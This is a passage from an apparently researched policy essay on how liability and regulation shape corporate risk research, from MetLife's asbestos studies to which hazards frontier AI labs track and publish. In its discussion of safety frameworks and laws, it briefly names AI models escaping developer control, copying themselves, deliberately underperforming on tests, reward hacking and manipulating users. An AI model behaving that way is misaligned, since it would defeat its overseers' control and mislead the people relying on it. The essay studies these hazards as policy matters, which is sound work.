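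The fullest account of the research is Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re Met Life's Motion for Judgment and [Proposed] Statement of Decision* (2008). Henry Plooy had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after working at a plant owned by Johns-Manville, one of the largest American asbestos companies. The judge proposed to hold MetLife liable for helping Johns-Manville deceive and injure its workers. MetLife disputed the claims. The proposed decision quotes the companies' letters at length.

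MetLife examined 126 workers with more than three years in the asbestos industry, drawn from five American plants. It diagnosed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by the dust, in 67 of them and found doubtful signs in another 39. Anthony Lanza, the MetLife doctor in charge, sent Johns-Manville the results in March 1931 and promised no publicity without the companies' consent. He reported that asbestos might cause lung disease more readily than silica, a mineral dust already known to be dangerous. A second study found considerable asbestosis in Canadian mines and mills. MetLife never published it, and Lanza later wrote that the disease did not come from mining.

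Lawsuits explain much of this caution. By 1935 MetLife estimated that workers were suing for well over $100 million in silica cases, and Johns-Manville had recently settled eleven asbestos suits. Lanza complained in a letter that the asbestos study had produced a mass of material "which we cannot print". Meanwhile, New Jersey legislators were considering whether to add asbestosis to the diseases covered by workers' compensation, which pays fixed amounts without a lawsuit.

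In December 1934 Lanza gave Johns-Manville a proof of a report on the American plants. The company's outside lawyer replied that the company had been telling the legislators that asbestosis differed substantially from silicosis, the disease caused by silica, and that an official report saying the same would help if it decided to oppose the bill. The lawyer wanted Lanza to remove the suggestion that asbestos might be the more harmful dust. Vandiver Brown, the company's general counsel, also asked for a sentence describing asbestosis as the milder disease. A federal journal published the report in January 1935 with both changes.

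The sentence about a milder disease had been in Lanza's 1931 report, so Brown was asking him to restore it. The deletion is harder to defend. Johns-Manville gave no scientific reason for either change, and the Alameda County Superior Court concluded that MetLife had made them because the company asked. The published report still included the statement that enlarged hearts were common among workers with asbestosis.

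Lanza did not share all of Johns-Manville's aims. In 1931 he had wanted the law to cover asbestosis because he thought compensation would protect the industry from lawsuits. MetLife also had a commercial reason to please employers. It used its health services to sell them group insurance and tracked prospective customers in its annual reports. It began selling group policies to Johns-Manville in 1937. The judge found nothing connecting the research to MetLife's $4 million loan to the company in 1947.

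MetLife was much more open about other hazards. By 1944 it had distributed more than 1.275 billion health pamphlets, and in 1947 it offered employers brochures on silicosis, chromium and welding, but not on asbestos. A Johns-Manville doctor wrote in a 1933 memo that Lanza had advised against putting up warning posters, partly because of "the extraordinary legal situation". MetLife challenged the memo's authenticity, but the judge accepted it.

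Lanza was also a trustee of the foundation that ran the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Asbestos companies paid for animal experiments there, on condition that they could approve the results before publication. In 1943 the laboratory's head, Leroy Gardner, told Brown that 8 of 11 mice that breathed long asbestos fibres had developed malignant lung tumours. Gardner thought the experiment needed better controls and applied to the National Cancer Institute for money to repeat it, but the institute refused. At a 1947 meeting that Lanza attended, after Gardner's death, Brown said he hoped the scientist reviewing the manuscript would remove any mention of a link between asbestos and cancer.

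*MetLife and its corporate allies* makes the broader accusation that MetLife invented a limit for asbestos dust that it knew did not protect workers. David Egilman, who co-wrote the article, had testified as an expert in Plooy's case. The 1931 results give the accusation some support. Nine workers in the spinning areas had asbestosis, although in three of the four plants measured, dust there was below 5 million particles per cubic foot, the level that later became the standard.

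### Hurricane and wildfire models

Research is worth less to an insurer if it can't legally charge the price that the research supports. American states regulate the price of home insurance, so their rules influence which models of natural disasters are worth building.

A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible years of storms or fires and estimates the damage to insured buildings in each one:

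expected yearly loss = total simulated losses ÷ number of simulated years

These models are most useful for rare disasters. If a fire causing losses of 1,000 has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, an insurer needs to collect 20 a year to cover it. A twenty-year record will contain no such fire about two times in three, and an insurer relying on that record would collect nothing. If the record contains one fire, the insurer would collect 50 a year.

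Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several Florida insurers in 1992. Three years later the state created a commission to judge hurricane models, and insurers can use a model to justify their rates only if the commission has accepted it. This gave modelling companies a large market but also strict requirements, because the commission's standards tie the hurricane frequency in a model to the long-term historical record. After the destructive storms of 2004 and 2005, the modelling company RMS released a forecast of more frequent hurricanes over the next five years. Insurers could use it to decide how much reinsurance to buy, but not to set their rates in Florida.

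The regulators' caution turned out well, since no hurricane struck Florida from 2006 to 2015. The state also paid for a public model, led by Florida International University, that officials could compare with the private ones.

California went further and kept wildfire models out of rates. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to get the state's approval before changing their prices. Under the regulations that followed, insurers could use models for earthquakes but had to base the wildfire part of a home insurance rate on their losses over at least the previous 20 years.

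Insurers still used wildfire models for decisions that the rule left to them, such as which homes to refuse. So a homeowner in a dangerous area might lose cover because of a model that the insurer could not use to charge a higher price. In 2023 State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, stopped taking new applications. It cited building costs, the reinsurance market and the growing risk of catastrophes, so the ban on models was at most one cause.

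California changed the rule in December 2024. Insurers can now use wildfire models that the state has reviewed. In return, they must sell more policies in high-risk areas, generally until their market share there is at least 85 percent of their statewide share. The state's insurance department finished its first review, of a model from Verisk, in July 2025. The first insurers to use the new rule asked for higher rates and promised to cover more homes in fire-prone areas.

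The models must also take account of precautions such as clearing brush around a house. Modelling companies therefore have a stronger reason to study which precautions work, a question that had little effect on prices when insurers based rates on past losses. Consumer groups object that insurers will use models the public can't inspect to justify higher prices. Florida's experience lends their objection some support, because the forecast that its regulators kept out of rates would have raised prices just before a decade without hurricanes.

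### When the law makes insurers study themselves

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators decided that larger insurers should assess all the risks to their business, including the risk of breaking regulations. Under this rule, the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, an insurer sends its main state regulator a summary every year but keeps the detailed calculations to itself.

Hills, Hribar and Krupa (2025), in *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?*, examined what insurers did with this knowledge. Nearly all states adopted the rule between 2013 and 2017, though in different years, and exempted insurers with less than $500 million in annual premiums. The researchers could therefore compare insurers newly covered by the rule with those not yet covered or never to be covered. A change that affected the whole industry in one year would show up in both groups and cancel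 out.

The study covered 139 publicly traded insurers from 2007 to 2019. It measured misconduct by counting penalties in the Violation Tracker database for insurance violations, such as miscalculating claims or overcharging customers. After the rule took effect, an insurer's chance of receiving such a penalty in a given year rose by 6.5 percentage points. The rise began about two years after the rule and had not faded after five. It came mainly from more complex companies (11.3 points) and companies with earlier violations (10.7 points).

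The proposed explanation is that managers had overestimated the consequences of getting caught, and when they had to assess those consequences, they found that some violations were worth the risk. In a 2014 risk report, for example, one insurer rated regulatory trouble as medium in likelihood but low in impact.

Penalties reflect only the misconduct that regulators catch, so the rule may have improved detection rather than increased misconduct. Hills and colleagues reply that the increase was statistically significant only in states that did not receive the insurer's summary. But the difference between those states and the main regulator's state was not significant, which weakens this test. Penalties for other offences, such as unsafe workplaces, did not rise, which makes a general increase in enforcement less likely.

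If this explanation is right, forcing a company to study a risk can make its conduct worse when the penalties are small. Regulators would need to raise the penalties as well as require the research.

### How insurance changes what customers want to know

Insurers also affect what other companies choose to learn. Shavell found that strict liability gives companies good reason to investigate their risks, but his analysis left out insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle extended it to include insurance and companies that dislike uncertainty.

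In the earlier example, a company that always has to pay for harm expects to pay 17 if it tests its product and 24 if it doesn't. Testing also reduces the most the company could lose without insurance, from 80 for a claim to 52 for the test and a redesign.

If an insurer offers to cover the untested product for a fixed premium of 24, testing still saves the company 7 on average, but it replaces a certain cost of 24 with a 30 percent chance of paying 52. A company that dislikes uncertainty enough will buy the policy and skip the test.

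Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this danger of discovering that you belong to the expensive group "classification risk". They find that it can outweigh the benefits of knowledge under strict liability and under most versions of negligence, including one that treats failure to investigate as careless. Insurers can solve the problem by sharing the cost when the news is bad. In the example, an insurer could charge 17, pay for both the test and any redesign, and break even, while the company would save 7 for certain.

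The result also depends on what insurers can observe. In earlier work on how often accidents happen, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that customers always benefit from learning about their risks if insurers can't tell who has investigated them. Customers who know they are high-risk could then pose as uninformed, so insurers can't offer uninformed customers such good terms.

In the example, a company that cares only about its average costs would test with or without insurance, so the effect is likely to matter more for a doctor or a small manufacturer than for a company like Meta. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research showing that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims with their own money. But insurers can raise a customer's premium after a claim, which restores some of the reason to be careful.

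### Insurance for AI

Insurers have few past losses from which to price AI risks, and some have sought ways to avoid covering them. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion of AI-related claims for several kinds of liability policy. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. These steps show that insurers wanted the option to refuse AI risks, but they don't show how many customers lost cover.

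Other companies test AI systems before selling insurance for them. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and does a technical review of each system first. Armilla evaluates a customer's model before arranging cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard. These companies have good reason to study the failures most likely to produce a claim, such as wrong answers and data leaks.

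Catastrophes are a harder case. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurers could correct several weaknesses in how frontier labs handle them. A lab pays the full cost of its safety research but shares the benefit with the labs it is racing for customers. An insurer that covered several labs would gain from research that made all of them safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the paper.

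Trout thinks the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that covers a few major labs for the catastrophic risks ordinary policies exclude. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires labs to buy this cover, and would not let a lab meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers reduce harm. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz stress the limits of relying on insurers to do this, and Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff extend the argument to AI, using lessons from cybersecurity. Trout acknowledges that sceptics have real examples, including insurers that underpriced policies to win customers and some that encouraged policyholders to hide information.

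The maximum payout on a policy also limits how much research an insurer would fund. Suppose an insurer covers a lab for up to $1 billion, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that uses up the whole amount. Research that halved this chance would save the insurer $5 million a year, whether the disaster did $2 billion of damage or $200 billion. In the larger case, the same research would be worth $1 billion a year to society. A legal requirement for much higher cover would narrow the gap between the insurer's savings and society's, but only if the insurer had enough money to pay.

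A mutual insurer would also belong to the labs whose systems it studied. Lanza gave way to Johns-Manville even though Johns-Manville did not own MetLife, so a mutual's researchers might find it even harder to publish results that embarrassed a member. A law that required the insurance could also require the mutual to publish its results.

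## Which risks AI labs investigate

Trout's mutual insurer is only a proposal, and frontier labs still mostly decide for themselves which hazards of their models to study. Since 2025 they have done so under laws that name some hazards and omit others. The economic models and the history of older industries suggest three predictions about which hazards the labs will study.

Labs should study the hazards that a law names and requires them to assess before releasing a model. The company in the earlier examples tested only for the hazard that the rule named.

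Labs will probably do less research on harm to their present users when their own records would supply the proof. If a lab's researchers studied the logs of what its chatbot wrote to people who later became ill, and found that long conversations left lonely people worse off, a plaintiff could use the finding as the states used Meta's surveys. Testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent is legally safer, because no one has yet been harmed who could sue. The prediction does not extend to harm that outsiders can prove without the lab's records, such as a false citation in a court filing, since the lab may have to pay for that whether or not it investigates.

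Labs should also be more likely to investigate outsiders' misuse of a model than hazards that come from how the business makes money, because misuse is usually cheaper to fix. Suppose a filter for questions about nerve agents costs a lab 1 in lost sales, and a limit on how long people can talk to its chatbot costs 20. With the other numbers from the earlier example, and no risk of a ban, not testing costs 2.4. Testing costs 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3 if the fix is the filter and 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 if it is the time limit, so the lab tests only for misuse.

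### The hazards that the laws name

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
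- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the three kinds of incident in almost identical words. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

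Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) dates the code's final version to 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the code must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that these companies must also look for other risks in broad areas such as public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being.

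The largest labs publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI has two. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, explains how the company meets its legal duties. Google DeepMind uses one document for both purposes, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1.

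| Hazard | California and New York | EU code | OpenAI's own policy, April 2025 | OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Not tracked | Yes, but threat models unfinished | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, if the model acts without oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
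| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Partly, as AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | Not tracked | Yes, but no risk levels | Yes |
| Addiction and loss of skills | No | Only under broad headings | No | No | No |

The laws and the frameworks match closely, which is consistent with the first prediction. OpenAI's published legal framework so far covers exactly the four risks named in the EU code, even though the code also requires companies to look for others. The published document is a summary, so OpenAI may have considered more risks in the version it gives to regulators.

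The EU code gives labs a stronger reason to test than the American laws do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. This comes close to an evidence-before-sale rule, except that the company judges its own evidence. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework and to summarise their assessments when they release a model, but the developers set their own thresholds, and these duties don't stop them from releasing a model that does badly.

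The American definition also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. A chatbot that made people dependent on it could hurt far more than 50 people, but not in a single incident.

### What the frameworks leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by then on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores compare each company's written commitments with a deliberately ambitious standard, so they don't measure how much research the company does. The researchers work for SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

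Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of hazard, usually drawn from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. In the part of the scoring on how companies identify risks, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 percent for explaining why they left other hazards out, and no company did for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

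The narrow coverage of a framework like this isn't enough to establish the lab's motive. A lab that only wanted to satisfy regulators would cover just the expected hazards, but so would a lab that sincerely believed those few were the worst.

OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The last condition excludes most harm that builds up slowly, much as California's "single incident" requirement does. Requiring the danger to be measurable also favours hazards that people already know how to test for. Meta uses similar criteria, and Stelling and colleagues note that neither company explains which criteria the excluded hazards fail to meet.

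Cohere left out nuclear weapons and models that act on their own because, it said, studies of these risks were not yet methodologically mature. This is a reasonable objection to weak studies, but a company that ignores a hazard for this reason will not help the research to mature. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by keeping a second group of "research categories", such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests, for which it is still developing assessments.

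Enforcement may encourage labs to promise less. Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. A lab that commits to studying an extra hazard therefore takes on a legal risk that a less ambitious rival avoids. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks relied on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". The law is unlikely to have caused much of this vague wording, because the OpenAI and Anthropic versions they scored date from April and May 2025, before SB 53 became law.

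### What companies and universities publish

Frameworks record what a lab intends to test, while papers give some idea of what its researchers have worked on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities.

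To find safety papers, they first searched for titles and abstracts containing words such as "safety", "bias" or "alignment". They then used a language model to select the papers that were really about safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. This left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They also weighted papers by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

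After that adjustment, safety made up about 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended, and on testing and evaluation. Both mostly deal with models before their release. Research on bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for eight sensitive topics. The table gives their adjusted counts and each count as a share of that group's generative AI papers.

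| Topic | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medical uses | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
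| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Papers on any of these topics made up 4 percent of the companies' output and 6 percent of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of models in use. As signs that these risks are already real, they cite nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, as well as lawsuits over chatbots that plaintiffs call addictive by design. They explain the neglect by arguing that companies have economic reasons not to investigate or publicise findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation.

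The counts give this explanation only limited support. Companies published proportionally less than universities on medical uses and misinformation, but twice as much on accuracy, a common complaint of present users. That can still fit the theory, because customers can see false answers for themselves and will pay for a more accurate model. The two groups published equally little on persuasion and flattery, and nothing on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. University scientists don't risk being sued over ChatGPT, so fear of lawsuits can't fully explain the lack of research on these topics.

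Some results also go against the third prediction. Spam, phishing and disinformation are mainly the work of outsiders, yet the share of research companies devoted to them was only a third of the share at universities. Anthropic has also published research on faults in the model itself, including flattery and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. Companies' occasional public reports on misuse fit the prediction better. Strauss and colleagues say these reports deal almost entirely with malicious users, such as the fraudsters, malware writers and political bot networks that Anthropic described in 2025, and ignore profitable uses that may do as much harm.

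These figures have serious limitations. The sample leaves out system cards, the reports labs publish about individual models, where many safety tests appear. The researchers also did not collect papers from Meta's website, and a keyword search will miss studies that use other words. Most importantly, a count of papers can't show whether a company never studied addiction or studied it and kept the results private. Strauss and colleagues want the law to give outsiders access to company data, and the research gaps they report support that proposal, but readers can check their methods and counts.

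### Addiction and loss of skills

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for two harms that the laws don't name, addiction to AI assistants and deskilling. Deskilling means that people lose abilities, such as critical thinking, because they leave the work to a machine. The researchers searched the technical reports and system cards of seven American and Chinese model families from 2022 to 2025, so their study covers documents that Strauss and colleagues left out.

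The count included any discussion of a risk, test for it or plan to reduce it. Discrimination and hate speech appeared in the documents from the beginning of the period, and cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Addiction and deskilling received very little attention.

Their search of leading AI conferences gave a similar result. In 2025 these conferences published about 18,000 papers, more than 2,000 of them about safety. Ten dealt with threats to mental health or thinking, including two on addiction and none on deskilling. This suggests that few of the people who build AI systems study these harms, though the count leaves out work by psychologists and education researchers, who publish elsewhere.

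Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five connected causes. The first is legal compliance, since companies that ignore a regulated risk face fines or the loss of a market. The others are commercial interests, the relative ease of detecting some harms, the attraction of problems that promise quick progress, and industry's influence over academic research. They say the list is based heavily on their own perception, and they did not test it.

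Labs probably neglect these harms partly because they are hard to measure. A tester can check in seconds whether a model gives instructions for making a bomb. To find out whether it weakens people's ability to write, researchers would have to follow many users for months and compare them with similar people who did not use it. Even a lab with no fear of regulators might put off such a study. But the labs already have the logs of over a billion people's conversations, so they could start more cheaply than anyone else.

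Industry's influence over academic research makes comparisons with universities harder to interpret. If professors choose topics because the labs have made them fashionable or have provided tests and data for studying them, university research is not an independent measure of what labs would study without legal pressure. The equal shares of company and university research on persuasion and addiction could then mean that liability discouraged companies from studying these topics and that universities followed them.

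### Persuasion as a test of timing

Persuasion is a better test case because one lab stopped tracking it shortly before a regulator named it. OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of late 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk that the company planned to track.

OpenAI replaced that framework on 15 April 2025 with a version that did not track persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the next day, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

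OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion came at an odd time if the threat of regulation determined what labs track. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had appeared in March, and AI companies were commenting on it in workshops, so OpenAI had the chance to follow the drafting closely. Three months after OpenAI's decision, the final code named harmful manipulation as one of the four risks that companies must always assess.

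Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists the first two versions as dating from 17 May 2024 and 4 February 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version on 22 September 2025, with a new threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

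The company made this change ten and a half weeks after the EU published its code, which fits the first prediction. But Flynn and colleagues say that the threshold built on the company's earlier research into how AI systems manipulate people. A spokesperson also told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new tests with human participants. Such tests take a long time to design and run, so some of this work had probably begun before the final code appeared. Drafts of the code may have prompted it, or the researchers may simply have been interested in the subject.

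OpenAI restored manipulation to its published list of risks on 28 May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework, almost certainly because of the law. OpenAI wrote the document to meet legal requirements, and of the laws it names, only the EU code singles out manipulation.

OpenAI sets out three levels of risk for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each level can do. It sets no levels for manipulation, the new entry, and calls its approach there "exploratory". It also argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand.

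The argument has some merit, because an influence campaign needs fake accounts, money and an audience as well as a persuasive model, and a laboratory test captures little of the first three. But monitoring only finds a campaign after it has started. Google DeepMind faced the same difficulty with laboratory tests and still thought tests with human participants were worth doing.

These dates suggest that a law can get a company to list a hazard without getting it to do much research on it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the same code to follow but chose different amounts of testing, so something other than the code affected how seriously they took the problem, as was also true of Exxon and its rivals.

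Both labs also define manipulation mainly as something outsiders do with their models. OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference, and Google DeepMind's framework lists manipulation under misuse. Neither definition separately mentions a chatbot that persuades its own users to keep talking or to pay for a subscription. This is the clearest support for the third prediction, because the labs concentrate on manipulation by outsiders even though manipulation can also serve their own commercial interests.

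### Whether the labs or the lawmakers came first

The strongest rival explanation for the match between laws and frameworks is that lawmakers copied the labs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which dates the first pilot to September of that year. OpenAI published its first framework a few months later, and Google DeepMind published its voluntary *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in May 2024. California's law and the EU code came more than a year later.

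Lawmakers acknowledge that they drew on the companies' own frameworks. In SB 53's findings, California declares that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, and New York's act contains almost the same sentence. The EU code's safety chapter was drafted over nine months, with comments from AI companies throughout. OpenAI's legal framework draws on METR's original proposal.

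Concern about catastrophe is also older than the frameworks. Strauss and colleagues trace alignment research to writers who had warned since the early 2000s that a highly capable AI might escape human control. They see the influence of these ideas on the labs as a problem because it draws attention away from present harm. But if their history is right, many researchers were already worried about weapons and loss of control when they joined the labs, and would have studied both without any law.

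Unlike the threat of regulation, this account explains why labs study loss of control even though the danger lies in the models they sell and no cheap filter would remove it. It also explains why their own policies go further than the laws require. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's older, voluntary policy to be more comprehensive than the separate compliance framework the company published in December 2025.

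However, the order of events is weaker evidence than it looks, because the threat of a law can influence a company long before the law exists. The EU was already negotiating its AI Act in 2023. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models than SB 53. The governor vetoed it and set up a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis of SB 53, according to the California State Assembly. A lab that wanted to influence these rules had good reason to publish a framework first, much as Shaw wanted Exxon to have data ready before Congress acted. But labs write frameworks for outsiders, so the frameworks are much weaker evidence of motive than Shaw's internal memo.

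The labs may also have influenced the law. Officials may have copied the industry's list of hazards, including its omissions, as happened with the sugar industry's dental report, though here this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. The labs listed the hazards that worried their staff, and lawmakers adopted the list because it was the best one available. The law now discourages labs from removing hazards from the list, but not from leaving it incomplete.

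On current evidence, the rival account better explains why labs began studying weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the law better explains why OpenAI listed manipulation again in 2026. Neither is needed to explain the shortage of research on addiction, which is hard to study and which university AI researchers have also neglected.

A law that named a hazard before labs had begun to study it would provide a much better test. If a state required developers to assess addiction before releasing a chatbot, researchers could repeat Chalkidis and Søgaard's search of system cards and see whether the cards mentioned addiction more often. They would need to compare developers under the law with developers outside it, since a scandal or a new way of measuring addiction could increase research everywhere. Such comparisons would be rough, because a change of policy at one lab could alter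 the result. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for the most advanced models.

Removing a rule would be even more informative. If the EU took manipulation off its list of risks and Google DeepMind continued its tests with human participants, the company would evidently have its own reasons for the research. If it stopped the tests within a year but kept the rest of its safety budget the same, the rule would more likely have been the reason for them.

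Researchers could answer much of the question sooner with the labs' internal records, which would show how many people and how much computing power each lab gave to each hazard, month by month, since 2022. OpenAI, for example, could compare its work on persuasion before April 2025, in the following year, and after it listed manipulation again. SB 53 requires labs to summarise the assessments they make under their frameworks, but not to publish how much effort they put into each hazard.

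## Which findings AI labs publish

SB 53 requires labs to publish summaries of some of their assessments, but labs decide whether to publish most of what they learn about their models. The economic models and the older cases suggest that labs will publish findings that apply to the whole industry, support a rule they can already meet, or are bound to come out. Labs will probably be most reluctant to publish evidence that one of their own products is harming people now.

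Suppose publishing a bad result costs a lab 10 in lost sales and legal claims. If the lab stays quiet and the result comes out anyway, it loses 40, because it also looks dishonest. The lab does better by publishing once the chance of exposure passes 25 percent. If every rival's model has the same fault, customers can't switch to a safer one, and publishing might cost only 4. The lab then does better by publishing once that chance passes 10 percent.

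### OpenAI's research on jobs

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harm. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the report. The sources said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham's in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between serious research and working as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

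OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. After Cunningham left, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems (Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*).

The New York Times carried a similar report by Jasmine Sun in spring 2026. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises it. Sun's anonymous sources said that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

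- the environmental effects of AI
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between city and country users
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the five studies would have found. Lehane told Sun that the company preferred "applied physics" to "theoretical physics", and he did not deny that some research had lost priority.

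If these reports are right, they are evidence against the prediction that labs will publish industry-wide findings. Every lab's models could replace workers, and a lawsuit against OpenAI for making a profession obsolete is unlikely to succeed. But a finding that applies to all labs can still lead to a tax or rule covering all of them, and local governments were already fighting over data centres. Of the five subjects, only career advice concerned how ChatGPT might affect its own users, so fear of liability explains little of the list.

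Sun's sources also described a policy of not releasing research on a problem until OpenAI had a solution. Such a policy would favour publishing research on hazards that are cheap to fix, much as the company in the earlier example tests only when the redesign costs little. It would also hold back research on the problems where outsiders could help most.

OpenAI continued to publish research on jobs. Kollmeyer, in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, reports that in April 2026 the company's economists estimated that 18 percent of American jobs were at relatively higher risk of being eliminated soon, and that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to be lost. A company that published only favourable results would publish this one, though it may also be correct. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls early findings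 in this field weak signals, because lasting effects would probably take years to show up in employment data. A careful economist might hold back an alarming result for that reason, but should apply the same caution to reassuring results.

### What OpenAI has published about its users

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. A month later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the safety of children who use chatbots (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

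On 27 October OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, this comes to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025) gives the same totals.

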